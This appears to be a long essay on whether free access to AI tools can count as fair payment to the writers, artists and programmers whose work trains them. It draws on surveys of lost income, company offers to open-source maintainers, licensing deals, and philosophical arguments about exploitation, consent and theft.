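In autumn 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a British professional body, published a survey of 549 illustrators. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that 46 percent said they had lost work because a client chose to use AI, a higher share than in 2025. More than half said their income had fallen in the previous 12 months. AI had also created some work, as clients had hired 36 percent of respondents to copy an AI-generated picture.

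The Association of Illustrators' survey, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, may overstate how many illustrators have lost work to AI, because those who had lost work had more reason to answer. The invitation opened by listing reduced fees, style imitation and unauthorised use among the effects some illustrators were seeing, which may have put off people with nothing to report and prompted others to blame AI. On the other hand, some illustrators may have lost work to AI without knowing it, since clients do not always explain why they stop commissioning them. The 46 percent figure also does not distinguish between an illustrator who lost one small job and one who lost most of her income.

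In January 2026, about 600 of the 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers responded to a survey, and 58 percent of respondents said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. The share was the same a year earlier, but Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* reports that the average loss had risen from about £14,400 to about £34,900. Puzzlingly, respondents' incomes still rose by 10 percent over the year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

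Both could be true, because a photographer can lose one client to AI and find another who pays better, and people who have given up photography don't usually answer a members' survey. The size of the loss is also partly guesswork, because respondents had to estimate what they would have earned from jobs they didn't get. Members were also showing 46 percent fewer photographs on their websites, according to PetaPixel, so new clients had less of their work to find. The association thinks this was most likely because members feared that AI companies would scrape their photographs.

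Some artists both find AI useful and lose income to it. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), which followed a group of Chinese digital painters over several years, reports that they came to use AI images as raw material and a source of ideas. By 2025, five of them reported shrinking pay, fewer opportunities or unemployment.

### Freelancers and translators

Freelance platforms keep records of jobs and pay, so researchers need not rely on what people remember or suspect. The best-known study, now old, is Hui, Reshef and Zhou's *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), which examined about 80,000 freelancers on the platform Upwork between January 2022 and April 2023. It compared writers with freelancers in less affected occupations before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Relative to the comparison group, writers got 2 percent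 fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2 percent less. Designers and artists lost almost exactly as much after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022.

The average freelancer in the data earned around $200 a month on the platform, so a 5.2 percent loss is about $10 a month. The figures cover only the first five months of ChatGPT, so they don't measure the effects of the far better models released since. Hui and colleagues also could not see whether freelancers had found work elsewhere.

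They found no sign that skill or a good record protected freelancers, and some evidence that the top freelancers lost most. One possible explanation they discuss is that AI narrows the gap between weaker and stronger workers. This would fit an experiment with customer-support staff, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15 percent on average and helped less experienced workers most. If beginners can do passable work with AI, clients may no longer think an expert's reputation is worth paying extra for.

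Demirci and colleagues (2025) studied the jobs that clients advertised. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work that AI could do had fallen by 21 percent relative to posts for more manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators arrived. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) cites these figures and draws on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh who use AI in their work. It calls their situation an "adoption bind" because they depend on the same tools that clients can use instead of hiring them. The copywriters in the example face a similar problem, since the spread of the chatbot has made each of them poorer, but any one of them who refuses to use it loses even more.

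Translators were competing with machines well before ChatGPT. Hui and colleagues cite earlier research which found that Google's machine translation reduced translators' employment. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises a later study by Teutloff and colleagues, who found large falls in demand for writing and translation on freelance platforms, especially for short jobs. A company that once paid someone to translate a single web page can now use a machine instead, even if it still hires a translator for a contract.

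### Stock images and websites

Stock photographs and illustrations are ready-made pictures that clients license for general use, so AI-generated pictures can replace them quite easily. *Dream machine* describes a Stanford business school study of a marketplace that began to admit AI-generated images. The total number of images soared, the number made by people fell sharply, and buyers tended to prefer the AI-generated ones.

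Websites can lose visits to AI tools. Someone who gets a good answer from a chatbot about how to fix a leaking tap does not need to open the forum where a plumber first explained it. A site funded by advertising loses the income from that visit, and a forum may also lose someone who would have answered another person's question. Hui and colleagues cite research indicating that ChatGPT replaced some of the questions and answers people would have posted on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

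A site that withdraws from AI answers may not get its visitors back. If the novelist's blog disappeared from Google's AI Overviews, the summary could draw on another blog and still answer readers' questions. An operator who is losing visits might stay in anyway, because a citation is better than nothing. Liu's finding that hardly any sites left AI Overviews is therefore poor evidence that the summaries do sites no harm.

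### Programmers compared with illustrators

So far, AI seems to have been better for programmers than for illustrators or translators. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) concludes that on freelance platforms AI has tended to replace language work and help people who do technical work. One possible reason is that companies want much more software when it becomes cheaper, whereas a children's book needs about the same number of pictures whatever they cost. Another is that a publisher can quickly judge whether a generated picture is good enough, while someone who can't program may struggle to tell whether generated code is safe. Better coding agents could reduce the need for programmers to check it.

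The available figures are not enough to settle the comparison. METR timed programmers at their tasks without tracking their pay, and the Association of Illustrators asked about lost work and income without timing anyone. Demirci and colleagues put writing and coding in the same category, so the 21 percent fall they found doesn't show which of the two lost more. A fair test would follow incomes in both occupations over several years, including those of people who refused to use AI or left the profession.

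National statistics come closer to such a test, though the most careful analysis stops in 2024. Makridis, in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, ranked American artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. The score was about 0.70 for music directors and composers, 0.54 for animators and 0.04 for dancers. Between 2017 and 2024, earnings followed much the same path in high-scoring occupations as in the others. Some high-scoring occupations had modestly weaker employment growth in 2023.

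Artists in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer hours from 2022 onwards, but their earnings rose only slightly in 2023, and part of that rise was lost the next year. Working longer for about the same income means earning less per hour. *Creative work in the age of generative AI*, a summary of the same research, suggests that artists may be spending more time on revisions, coordination and experiments without extra pay, or that higher pay may take time to arrive.

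More recent employment figures look worse. In *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, Politano (2026) reports that American creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. Previously, losses on that scale had come only with the recessions of 2001 and 2008. Politano warns that it is very hard to prove how many of these jobs AI eliminated, partly because media companies are reluctant to admit using it.

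Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) is more optimistic. It found that job adverts for creative professionals had risen over six months, and described the change as "redistribution rather than replacement". But Adobe sells AI tools to these professionals, and six months is a short time. Adverts can also increase while total employment falls, for example if companies replace people who leave with people who have AI skills.

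### Creators who do not use AI

If premise 2 is about every creator, it is probably false, because creators who avoid AI get none of the direct benefits and still face lower prices for their work. They may gain indirectly, for instance if AI helps their doctor, but so may everyone else.

It is not clear how many creators this describes. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) cites a survey of visual artists in which 85 percent refused to use generative AI at all. Makridis reports that about one in four American artists use AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, but his definition of an artist includes producers, art directors and disc jockeys. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) reports that more than half of the creative professionals in another survey use AI. The results evidently depend heavily on who counts as an artist and who chooses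 to respond.

Not everyone who avoids AI tools does so on principle. Foley reports that use is higher among people who can "afford to take the risk". An artist can lose her reputation if the public suspects her of using AI. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* notes that such accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and on newcomers who have not yet developed a recognisable style.

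## Whether access to AI tools can count as payment

Suppose that creators gain more from access to AI tools than they lose to competition from AI. The third premise of the reciprocity argument is that this gain is an adequate return for the use of their works. But a gain is not always a payment. If the council opens a park opposite a café, the owner may sell more coffee, but the council has not paid her for anything.

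### What a creator gets for contributing

Suppose a chatbot is worth £5 a month to the novelist, and competition from AI-written novels costs her £3 a month. She is £2 a month better off than if nobody had built chatbots. If the developer had left her novel and blog out of the training corpus, the chatbot would be almost exactly as good, and she would lose almost exactly as many sales to AI-written novels.

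| Situation | Worth of the chatbot to her | Loss to competition | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her work is in the corpus | £5 | £3 | £2 |
| The developer leaves out only her work | £5 | £3 | £2 |
| All creators withhold their work, so there is no chatbot | £0 | £0 | £0 |

The novelist gains £2 whether or not she contributes, so she earns nothing by contributing. Her neighbour, who has never published anything and has no sales to lose, gets the full £5. A farmhand paid in board and lodging, by contrast, would lose both if he stopped work. Some creators probably do gain by contributing. For example, a programmer whose little-known software is in the corpus may get a chatbot that knows how to use it.

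A defender can reply that considering creators one at a time is misleading, because the chatbot would not exist without their works. Some critics of the industry agree that chatbots depend on such works. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, argues that large language models could not exist without the shared stock of public writing, and cites a legal filing in which OpenAI said that training today's leading models without copyrighted works would be impossible. On the defender's view, the £2 is a return to creators as a group. People think of taxes similarly. One household's taxes make no difference to whether a town can afford a bridge, and visitors can cross it too, but the residents still get a bridge in return for their taxes.

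But the town owns its bridge, while the company owns the chatbot and charges for the best versions. It is also hard to see why creators should be singled out as the group that receives the return, when everyone else receives it too. And if creators could withhold their works together, they could ask for much more than £2 each.

Williams considers another version of the reply, in which AI companies give back to the commons because people use their tools to produce new knowledge, including many mathematical results. The companies would then resemble fertiliser makers, whose product makes other people's land more productive. Williams rejects the comparison mainly because most researchers do not work for profit, while AI companies hope to make fortunes. That difference doesn't seem decisive, since a rich company can sell something useful to a poor farmer. A bigger problem for the reply is that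 farmers pay for fertiliser. They may benefit from buying it, but the sale does not compensate them for anything the company took from their fields.

Any benefit to the group also has to be weighed against the new burdens AI places on it. Williams describes how AI-generated submissions have overwhelmed the people who check contributions to open-source software, Wikipedia and academic journals, and notes that Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with the help of language models. Many of these reviewers also helped write the material the models were trained on.

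### Access compared with cash

*Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* defines compensation as "monetary or non-monetary reimbursement" to a creative worker for the use of their work in training, so access to a chatbot could count.

The usual objection to payment in kind is that people can spend cash on whatever they value most. A translator who already pays $20 a month for an AI subscription would be equally happy with free access or $20 a month in cash, because free access saves her $20. A composer who would pay at most $8 a month for the same subscription would be $12 better off with the cash. A painter who refuses to use AI gets nothing from the subscription unless she can sell it. The composer is not unusual, since half of American users would give up all their AI tools for a month for about $11.

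Payment in kind can be better for a creator than cash. If a subscription is worth $8 a month to the composer and costs the company $3 to provide, she would rather have the subscription than the $3 in cash that the company could give her at the same expense. This argument applies to creators who like the tools, but not to the painter.

The company also controls what the payment is worth. It cannot easily remove a book from a trained model, but it can change or withdraw access whenever it likes. GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, sells an AI programming assistant called Copilot. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) paused free trials of the Pro plan because of abuse, though it kept a more limited free plan. On 1 June it moved every Copilot plan to usage-based billing, which GitHub (2026) described as a step towards a sustainable business. According to heise online's *GitHub removes free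 models from Copilot plans*, monthly prices stayed the same, but users now spend credits on each request, more powerful models use them up faster, and the free models are gone. GitHub may have had good commercial reasons for these changes, but a programmer who had accepted access as payment for her code could not have taken the code back when the terms changed.

Companies sell the better versions of their AI tools to creators on the same terms as to anyone else. The novelist may well get more out of a paid plan than it costs her, as customers usually do. But a baker who had taken a farmer's wheat would not settle the debt by selling the farmer bread at the normal price.

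### Dividing the gains

Suppose the company gains an average of £100 a month for each creator in the corpus, while each creator gains a net £2. Nobody is worse off, but an equal split of the combined £102 would give each side £51, so the company would have to pay every creator £49 a month on top of access.

A person can be exploited by a deal that benefits them. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer called attention to such cases, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) illustrates them with a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than with no water, but worse off than if the price had been fair. Similarly, a creator who gains £2 could still complain if a fair deal would have given her £20.

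It is difficult to say what makes a deal fair. If the hiker values staying alive at $1 million, the hiker gets 99.9 percent of the combined gain and the seller gets almost none. If a fair deal required an equal split, the hiker would be exploiting the seller, which is absurd. So the gap between the company's £100 and the creator's £2 does not by itself prove exploitation.

The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would have without a deal. The present division gives 100 × 2 = 200, while an equal split gives 51 × 51 = 2,601, the highest possible product if each extra pound is worth the same to both sides. But this calculation treats creators as one party that can refuse. A single novelist's refusal costs the company almost nothing, so the two have almost nothing to divide. Nash's solution also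 takes each side's bargaining position as given, even if it results from an injustice.

Wertheimer's own test is the price the parties would reach in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. In such a market, a blog post might sell for next to nothing, because a developer could use many others instead. Critics think the test accepts too much of how markets already work. Kuyumcuoğlu reports in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds it conservative.

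An older definition from economics gives a similar result. Under it, workers are exploited if they are paid less than the value one more worker adds. One more blog adds almost nothing to a large corpus, so by this definition a blogger who receives nothing is hardly exploited. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the definition can require different pay for identical work, since the first people hired add more than the last. An alternative is to compare pay with the average contribution, which in the example is up to £100.

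Both sides therefore need to be consistent about whether they mean one creator or all of them. If a critic argues that her own contribution makes no difference to what she receives, she should accept that it makes almost no difference to the company either. Defenders who say that creators together made the chatbot possible should accept that those creators' works account for a large part of the company's £100, so £2 each looks rather small.

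The economist John Roemer proposed a test for whether a group is exploited. A group is exploited if others dominate it and if, by withdrawing from the arrangement with a certain share of society's assets, it would become better off and everyone else would become worse off. If creators withdrew with only their own works, they would lose the chatbot and be £2 a month worse off. If they could also take an equal share of the world's data centres and other property, they might build a chatbot themselves and keep the profits. The test does not determine which comparison is right, so people who disagree about whether AI companies exploit creators may really disagree about who should own the data centres.

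### Is a small gain better than nothing?

Defenders of unequal deals often appeal to the non-worseness claim. They argue that if a company is free to have nothing to do with someone, dealing with her to the benefit of both cannot be morally worse than leaving her alone. A developer has no duty to train on the novelist's blog. If it had left all creators' works alone, she would have gone without her £2, so it seems odd to blame the developer for making her better off.

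But the claim applies only when both sides consent, both gain, and the deal does not harm outsiders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Developers mostly did not ask for consent, and translators who lost clients to AI did not gain overall. The claim is much better suited to defending a cheap licence that an author has accepted, though most philosophers who write about exploitation doubt that it is true even in that case.

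It does give governments a good practical reason not to respond to an unfair division by banning the training, because the novelist would then lose £2 and gain nothing. Making the company pay more would be better, as long as it still went ahead with the training. A company that gains £100 could afford to pay £49, but it might not be able to if competitors had already forced it to pass most of that gain on to customers.

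### The case for a larger company share

The company can also argue that it deserves more than half. If the £100 is revenue and the company spends £90 of it on chips, electricity and staff, only £10 is left. Adding the creator's £2 makes £12 to divide, or £6 each. Investors also took the risk that the model would fail, and those who back several developers need the successful ones to make up for the rest. The novelist also took a risk by spending years on a book that might not sell, but she did so in the hope of selling the book and would have done the same without AI.

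The importance of engineering is harder to judge. Many companies start from the same public data, so a defender could say that if one builds a much better model than another, the difference must come from computing power, engineering or private data. Williams draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the shared data, and calls the work done inside companies like OpenAI "incidental" by comparison. In support, Williams cites Kandpal and Raffel's calculation that paying people to write the training texts would be the largest cost of a major model. Their assumptions were generous to the companies, and if applied to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would underestimate the cost of producing it by a factor of 400.

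But the cost of making something is a poor guide to how much it contributes. A chatbot can't be made without both text and computing power, so there may be no fact about how much of it is due to each. Capital, risk and engineering are good reasons for the company to take more than an equal share, but they don't establish that £2 out of £102 is fair, because that depends on figures the example leaves out.

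Williams calls the actual return to contributors "a pittance", comparing the trillions of dollars that AI companies hope to earn with the low billions they currently expect to pay, mostly through one legal settlement. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because it sets hoped-for revenue against fairly certain payments and ignores costs. It also leaves out the value of access to AI tools.

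### Free subscriptions for open-source programmers

Some AI companies have given free access to creators who maintain open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. When GitHub put Copilot on general sale in June 2022, it charged $10 a month but gave free access to students and to maintainers of popular open-source projects. GitHub (2022) wrote that Copilot "distills the collective knowledge of the world's developers", that it would not have been possible without GitHub's community of students and creators, and that free access was a way to "give back".

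This is close to the reciprocity argument, but GitHub did not say that it was paying for code. It made the same offer to students, many of whom had presumably published very little, and chose maintainers by how popular their projects were. Students now have a separate plan, while maintainers can still get Copilot Pro free. GitHub reassesses their eligibility every month, so a maintainer whose project loses popularity can lose access even if her code has not changed.

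Anthropic made a larger offer in February 2026, described in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers* (Willison, 2026). The offer gave maintainers six months of a plan that normally cost $200 a month, worth $1,200 per person at list price. They had to be leading members of a project with at least 5,000 stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like or want to find again, or a million monthly downloads from NPM, a public collection of JavaScript software. They also had to have been active in the previous three months. People who didn't meet these criteria could apply if a lot of other software depended on theirs. Anthropic would accept up to 10,000 people, so the offer was worth at most $12 million in total.

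The cost to Anthropic could be quite different. The Decoder reported that a $200 subscription to Claude Code, its programming tool, might use up to $5,000 of computing a month, though a subscriber who rarely logged in would cost very little. The value to recipients also varies. Anthropic suspends billing for those who already pay, so a maintainer who would have bought the $200 plan anyway saves the full $1,200. A maintainer who does not want to use AI gets nothing, because Anthropic's *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions* forbid selling or transferring the subscription and give it "no cash value".

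Applications were due to close on 30 June, according to Dataconomy. Anthropic has since left the closing date open and widened the criteria. People can now qualify if their software has 200,000 downloads a month, for example, or if other projects have accepted 100 of their contributions in the past year. The limit is still 10,000 people, though Anthropic can raise it.

Anthropic does not present any of this as payment for training data. Its offer page calls the programme "our way of saying thank you", and the purpose stated in the terms is to "recognize and support" people who build open-source software. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches Claude for Open Source* (2026), Lydia Hallie explained the offer slightly differently, as a return for feedback from open-source developers that had helped shape Claude Code. Developers gave that feedback to the company directly, whereas the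 company collected the code it used for training.

The rules also fit a gift better than a payment. Applicants must have contributed publicly in the last 90 days, so a programmer who wrote a widely used library and then retired cannot qualify. Eligibility does not depend on whether Anthropic trained on the applicant's code. Recipients do not license their code to Anthropic or give up any claim over past training, although they let the company name them publicly. Anthropic can reject applicants who meet the criteria and end the programme without notice, which would be strange if it owed them payment.

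OpenAI followed in March with six months of ChatGPT Pro, which also cost $200 a month. Willison (2026), in *Codex for Open Source*, noted that OpenAI published no thresholds, though its form included questions about stars, downloads and a project's importance. Some projects can also get credits for running OpenAI's models in their own software, from a $1 million fund. In its own *Codex for Open Source*, OpenAI thanks maintainers for keeping software working, again without mentioning training data. OpenAI can revoke the benefits for any reason under its *Codex for Open Source Program Terms*.

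Both companies also have an obvious commercial motive. daily.dev's summary of an article in The New Stack describes the programmes as a way to get coding tools to influential maintainers. This motive does not make the subscriptions less useful to recipients, but a company might offer likely customers a free trial even if it had never trained on their code.

There may be a legal reason not to describe the subscriptions as payment. A company that says it needs no permission to train on public code would weaken its position by suggesting that it owed programmers something for that code. Neither company has given this reason.

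### Licences paid partly in credits

AI companies sometimes use access as payment for training data when they negotiate with a large rightsholder. In May 2024 OpenAI made a deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including "cash and credits for use of OpenAI technology" (quoted in The Japan Times, 2024). In return, OpenAI can use current and archived articles to train its models and answer users' questions, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI’s News Corp deal licenses content from WSJ, New York Post*. Newsday reported that the two companies would not discuss the deal's value or length, so it is not known how much of the total is credits.

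These credits avoid most of the objections to a free chatbot account. News Corp receives them because it supplies its articles, and could have refused the deal if it thought the credits were worth too little. It also gets cash, and a company of its size can probably find some use for AI. The deal shows that access can be part of a genuine payment, but it also suggests that a seller with real bargaining power will not settle for access alone.

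OpenAI also donates credits. In July 2026 it promised the American Journalism Project, a non-profit that supports local news, $5 million in funding and $3 million in technology credits over two years. An OpenAI executive described its partnerships with local news as "consistent with our mission", and Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) reports that the company does not regard them as commercial necessities. Whether OpenAI's credits count as payment therefore depends on what the company receives for them.

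Even when credits count as payment, they go to the rightsholder. A reporter whose articles are in News Corp's archive benefits only if her employer shares the money or gives her a tool she wants. Under a 2024 deal with OpenAI, Reddit supplies its content to ChatGPT and uses OpenAI's models to build features for its users and moderators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Inks Content Deal With News Corp*. Those features can benefit individual creators directly, but they go to whoever uses Reddit now, whether or not they have ever posted, so a plumber who answered hundreds of questions on its forums and then left does not benefit.

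## Whether creators have a claim to be asked

The consent objection assumes that creators were entitled to refuse. If you paint your own front door a colour your neighbour dislikes, you do not wrong her by not asking first, and you owe her nothing for it. Similarly, if creators have no right over training, developers did nothing wrong by not asking them, and do not need to make up for the lack of consent by offering a free chatbot.

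Any argument that creators have a right to be asked before AI is trained on their work has to account for human learning. People learn to write by reading and to draw by looking, mostly from works that others own, and hardly anyone thinks they should ask first. In *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, Bozenhard (2026) describes the main difficulty as finding a right that would let creators restrict AI training without also restricting what people learn from one another.

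### Benefits that creators do not own

A spillover is a benefit that a person's activity gives to others without payment. In *Property, Intellectual Property, and Free Riding*, the legal scholar Mark Lemley gives the example of a front garden. Passers-by enjoy the flowers, but the gardener has no right to charge them. Similarly, the owner of a popular shop cannot bill the obscure shop next door for the customers it gains from being nearby.

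Lemley thinks authors and inventors should be in much the same position. Authors need some protection, because otherwise rivals could sell copies of a new book for little more than the cost of printing, and few people could afford to write. But once authors can cover their costs and make a reasonable profit, he sees no economic reason to give them more. Lemley and Frischmann (*Spillovers*, 2006) add that innovations are worth far more to society than to the innovators, and that there is good evidence these spillovers encourage further innovation.

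Gordon (1992), in *On Owning Information*, came to a similar view by studying when courts make people give up unfair gains. American judges had come to favor the principle that nobody should reap where another has sown. The Supreme Court had relied on it in 1918 to stop a news agency from copying a rival's fresh news. Gordon argues that the principle would forbid education if judges took it literally, because every student benefits from earlier people's work. Courts don't normally make someone pay for a benefit without a prior agreement to pay. Even if a magic computer could work out at no cost who owed what to whom, she thinks charging people for their common heritage would destroy part of its value.

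Craig (2025), in *The AI-Copyright Trap*, calls it a fallacy to assume that whatever has value must have an owner. Contributors to Lawfare concede that it may be unfair for AI companies to keep all the profit, but point out that copyright law routinely allows this kind of unfairness because the law's purpose is to encourage new work. Both are good replies to a creator whose only complaint is that a company has profited from her work.

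Training may not be a spillover. Gordon's rule about unrequested benefits doesn't cover things the law already treats as property, such as a farmer's wheat. Lemley's passers-by look at the flowers from the pavement and don't take cuttings. A developer makes several complete copies of a book to train on it. The two sides disagree about whether this copying is more like looking or more like taking a cutting, so calling the benefit a spillover assumes the point in dispute.

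Lemley's test could even favour creators. Suppose a novel costs its author £30,000 in time and expenses, earns her £35,000, and is worth £200,000 to its readers. On Lemley's view, she has no claim to the other £165,000. But if competition from AI-written novels reduces her earnings to £25,000, she no longer covers her costs, and Lemley accepts that free riding matters when it has this effect. A right to refuse would then help her only if refusals reduced the competition or developers paid her at least £5,000 for permission. The right also could not encourage her to write novels she has already written.

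### Harm without theft

In *Is AI art theft?* (2024), the philosopher Shoemaker agrees that image generators harm artists but denies that the generators steal from them. Shoemaker imagines an illustrator, David Davidson, whose fans discover that a program can make pictures in his style within seconds. Davidson can complain that he is losing commissions, that the company behind the program is profiting from a style he spent years developing, and that he can no longer control what people make in it.

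Shoemaker takes the lost commissions seriously, but compares them to the losses weavers suffered when power looms arrived. Nobody had copied the weavers' work, yet they suffered too, and Shoemaker sees no reason artists deserve more protection than other workers whose skills a machine has made less valuable.

Copyright would have to work more like a patent to protect Davidson from a company that profits from his style. A patent is hard to get but lets an inventor stop other people from making or using the invention at all, whereas copyright covers every sketch automatically and mainly prevents copying. If copyright were as broad as a patent, artists would need a licence from everyone who had influenced them, and a struggling painter might owe large media companies more than she could collect from others. Davidson's complaint about losing control of his style would also apply to a human imitator.

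Shoemaker also considers Immanuel Kant's theory that someone who publishes a book without permission forces its author to speak. Training does not present the author's words to an audience, so it does not force anyone to speak in this sense. Craig similarly argues that copyright protects communication between people, and that software that turns a text into statistics does not receive the author's message. She concludes that developers don't need the copyright owner's consent.

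Defenders of AI training can use either Craig's argument or the more familiar one that AI should be free to read and learn as people do, but they would have trouble using both. If a model is not a reader, training on a book is not much like reading it, and our tolerance of human readers is no longer a good reason to tolerate training.

Another objection is that Shoemaker and Craig pay more attention to the finished model than to the copies made to train it. Shoemaker compares an image generator to a notebook in which a visitor to the Louvre has recorded the heights, materials and curves of the sculptures. The notebook contains no sculpture. But the visitor didn't need to make replicas to fill it, whereas developers do copy the works, and models sometimes memorise parts of them. Shoemaker could reply that a copy nobody looks at doesn't harm the artist. That seems plausible for a temporary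 file, but less so for a permanent library of pirated books.

*Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right that would restrict AI but not human artists, on the grounds that AI systems can process vast amounts of material. Shoemaker thinks such a restriction would be an arbitrary remedy for free riding, since human artists also benefit from earlier art without paying.

However, scale can be a good reason to treat similar acts differently. A village might let anyone fish in its lake with a rod but forbid trawlers, although both take fish. The ban would protect the stock of fish without giving each angler a veto, and the village might instead let trawlers in for a fee. The scale of AI training is likewise a good reason to limit it or charge for it, but a weaker reason to ask every creator for permission. Shoemaker accepts that scale matters, comparing AI images to an invasive plant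 that crowds out native ones, and recommends much more public funding for the arts.

### Goetze on stolen labour

Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, defends the artists' accusation but admits that some versions of it fail. Training is not like a museum robbery, because the artists still have their pictures. Image generators seldom reproduce a picture from the training data, and beginners also imitate other people's styles. Goetze thinks the accusation is really about stolen labour, and supports it with John Locke's seventeenth-century theory of property:

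1. People own themselves, and therefore own their labour.
2. If they work on materials they are free to use, they mix their labour with the materials and own the result.
3. Artists work on materials that nobody owns, such as ideas, language and techniques, so they own their works.
4. Nobody may make a product out of another person's property without permission, even if they add labour of their own. A baker who steals grain has no right to the cake.
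5. Developers make models out of artists' works without permission, so they have no right to use the works in this way.

Philosophers have long argued about what it means to mix labour with something. Robert Nozick asked whether someone who pours their tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or has just wasted the juice. Goetze sets this problem aside. The problem may be less serious for a novel, since most of its value comes from the author's work.

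The fourth step is more doubtful. A novelist can still sell a novel after a company has trained on it, whereas the farmer cannot sell grain that somebody has stolen. And if using a work without permission is theft, then a painter who studies another painter's brushwork is also a thief. Goetze agrees that this would be unacceptable, but replies that artists share their work knowing that other artists will learn from it, and generally approve. They did not expect companies to gather billions of pictures to build an image generator. Goetze compares these artists to people who give Facebook personal details to keep in touch with friends, and who may reasonably object when the company uses those details to target advertising.

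On this view, using someone's work in ways they didn't expect when they shared it requires their explicit consent. This doesn't restrict human learning, but it may restrict some research. For example, a scholar might run a program over 10,000 novels to find out when people stopped using a word. Few of the novelists would have expected that, so the scholar would seem to need their consent too.

Some researchers do ask creators for permission. For *FicSim* (2025), a dataset for comparing long stories, researchers wrote individually to the fan fiction writers whose work they wanted, explained how they would use it, had the writers sign consent forms and let them withdraw at any time. Doing this for several billion documents would be far harder. That is a serious practical problem for a developer, but a duty can exist even when it is difficult to meet.

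Goetze also has to show that taking is wrong where no norm exists, and borrows an example from Spiekermann and colleagues, who say it would be wrong to copy someone's notes in secret, whatever good came of it. But notes are usually private, unlike blog posts. A closer case would be a teacher who puts her worksheets online for other teachers and later finds that a company has studied them to design a paid course that competes with her lessons. Goetze's argument will be more persuasive to people who think the company should have asked, even if it copied none of her sentences, than to people who think she took this risk by making the worksheets public.

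Goetze gives another reason for treating AI differently, based on Locke's condition that anyone who takes from common resources must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Training doesn't use up any pictures, but Goetze extends the condition to artists' opportunities. A human artist works slowly from a few references, while an image generator draws on its whole training corpus and can fill the market quickly. Goetze argues that royalties would not fix this, because artists would still have fewer opportunities.

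Asking for permission might not protect creators from losing work to AI. If half of all illustrators agreed to training, the other half could lose just as much work to the resulting generator. The loss of work is therefore a reason to oppose the product or to share its profits more widely, but it gives little support to a right to be asked.

Goetze's remaining argument, about respect, is closer to the consent objection because it does not depend on creators losing money. Repeatedly using people's work without regard for what they want ignores their autonomy, and Goetze thinks this can damage their self-respect. Goetze quotes the artist Karla Ortiz, who said of her work in the training data, "It feels like my identity." Someone who once posted a tip about a blocked drain probably feels less strongly, and the argument would be weaker in their case.

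### The gallery analogy

In *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), the philosopher James McIntyre tries to limit AI training without limiting human learning. According to Bozenhard, McIntyre first supposes that creators have rights as broad as a patent, so that learning from their works would need permission. People would usually be exempt, because their right to freedom of thought outweighs the creator's right. An AI model has no moral status, and so has no such right to weigh against the creator's. But McIntyre ultimately doubts that authorship gives anyone such broad rights.

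This argument may protect human learning better than it protects human art. Freedom of thought lets an engineer read a patent and think about it, but doesn't let her sell the machine it describes. If creators' rights resembled patents, a painter might be free to study another's landscapes and still need a licence to sell landscapes influenced by them. Defenders of AI could also say that the people who build and use a model have freedom of thought, even if the model has none.

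McIntyre prefers an argument from art galleries. A gallery can let visitors look at the pictures but forbid photography. Similarly, the owner of a website can admit human readers and refuse crawlers that collect training data. Readers can still learn whatever they like, and the argument doesn't require creators to own anything as broad as a patent.

Bozenhard objects that the right belongs to whoever runs the gallery or website, who is often not the artist. McIntyre accepts this, but says that creators can sometimes negotiate protection from the owners. Bozenhard doubts that many could, because a few famous artists have that influence but most depend on galleries and large platforms to reach buyers. Some platforms also want the work for their own models. Bozenhard's example is Meta, which trains on public Instagram and Facebook posts dating back to 2007 and in many countries gives users no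 practical way to opt out. An illustrator who finds her clients on Instagram must either accept this or lose her audience.

The analogy is also weak because a gallery's rules bind only the people who come in, and a developer may never visit the novelist's blog. It may instead download a copy from Common Crawl, which is more like finding a photograph of the painting in somebody else's album. McIntyre's argument is strongest when a creator runs her own site, states there that AI crawlers are not allowed, and a company crawls it anyway.

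### Taking responsibility for influences

Bozenhard suggests a different basis for restricting AI training. He says artists have an "inspirational responsibility" for how they use other people's work. We blame a plagiarist, and we praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer's *Odyssey* in *Ulysses*. We can also ask an artist why she borrowed something and whether she gave credit. Even someone who is only learning can be responsible in this way, since we might ask why they are reading a book of misogynistic jokes.

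Bozenhard argues that nobody can sensibly blame, praise or question an AI model. Creative communities rely on people taking responsibility for their influences, because this supports trust, originality and proper credit. Bozenhard therefore thinks the difference between human and machine learning matters morally and could justify restricting AI training without restricting human learning.

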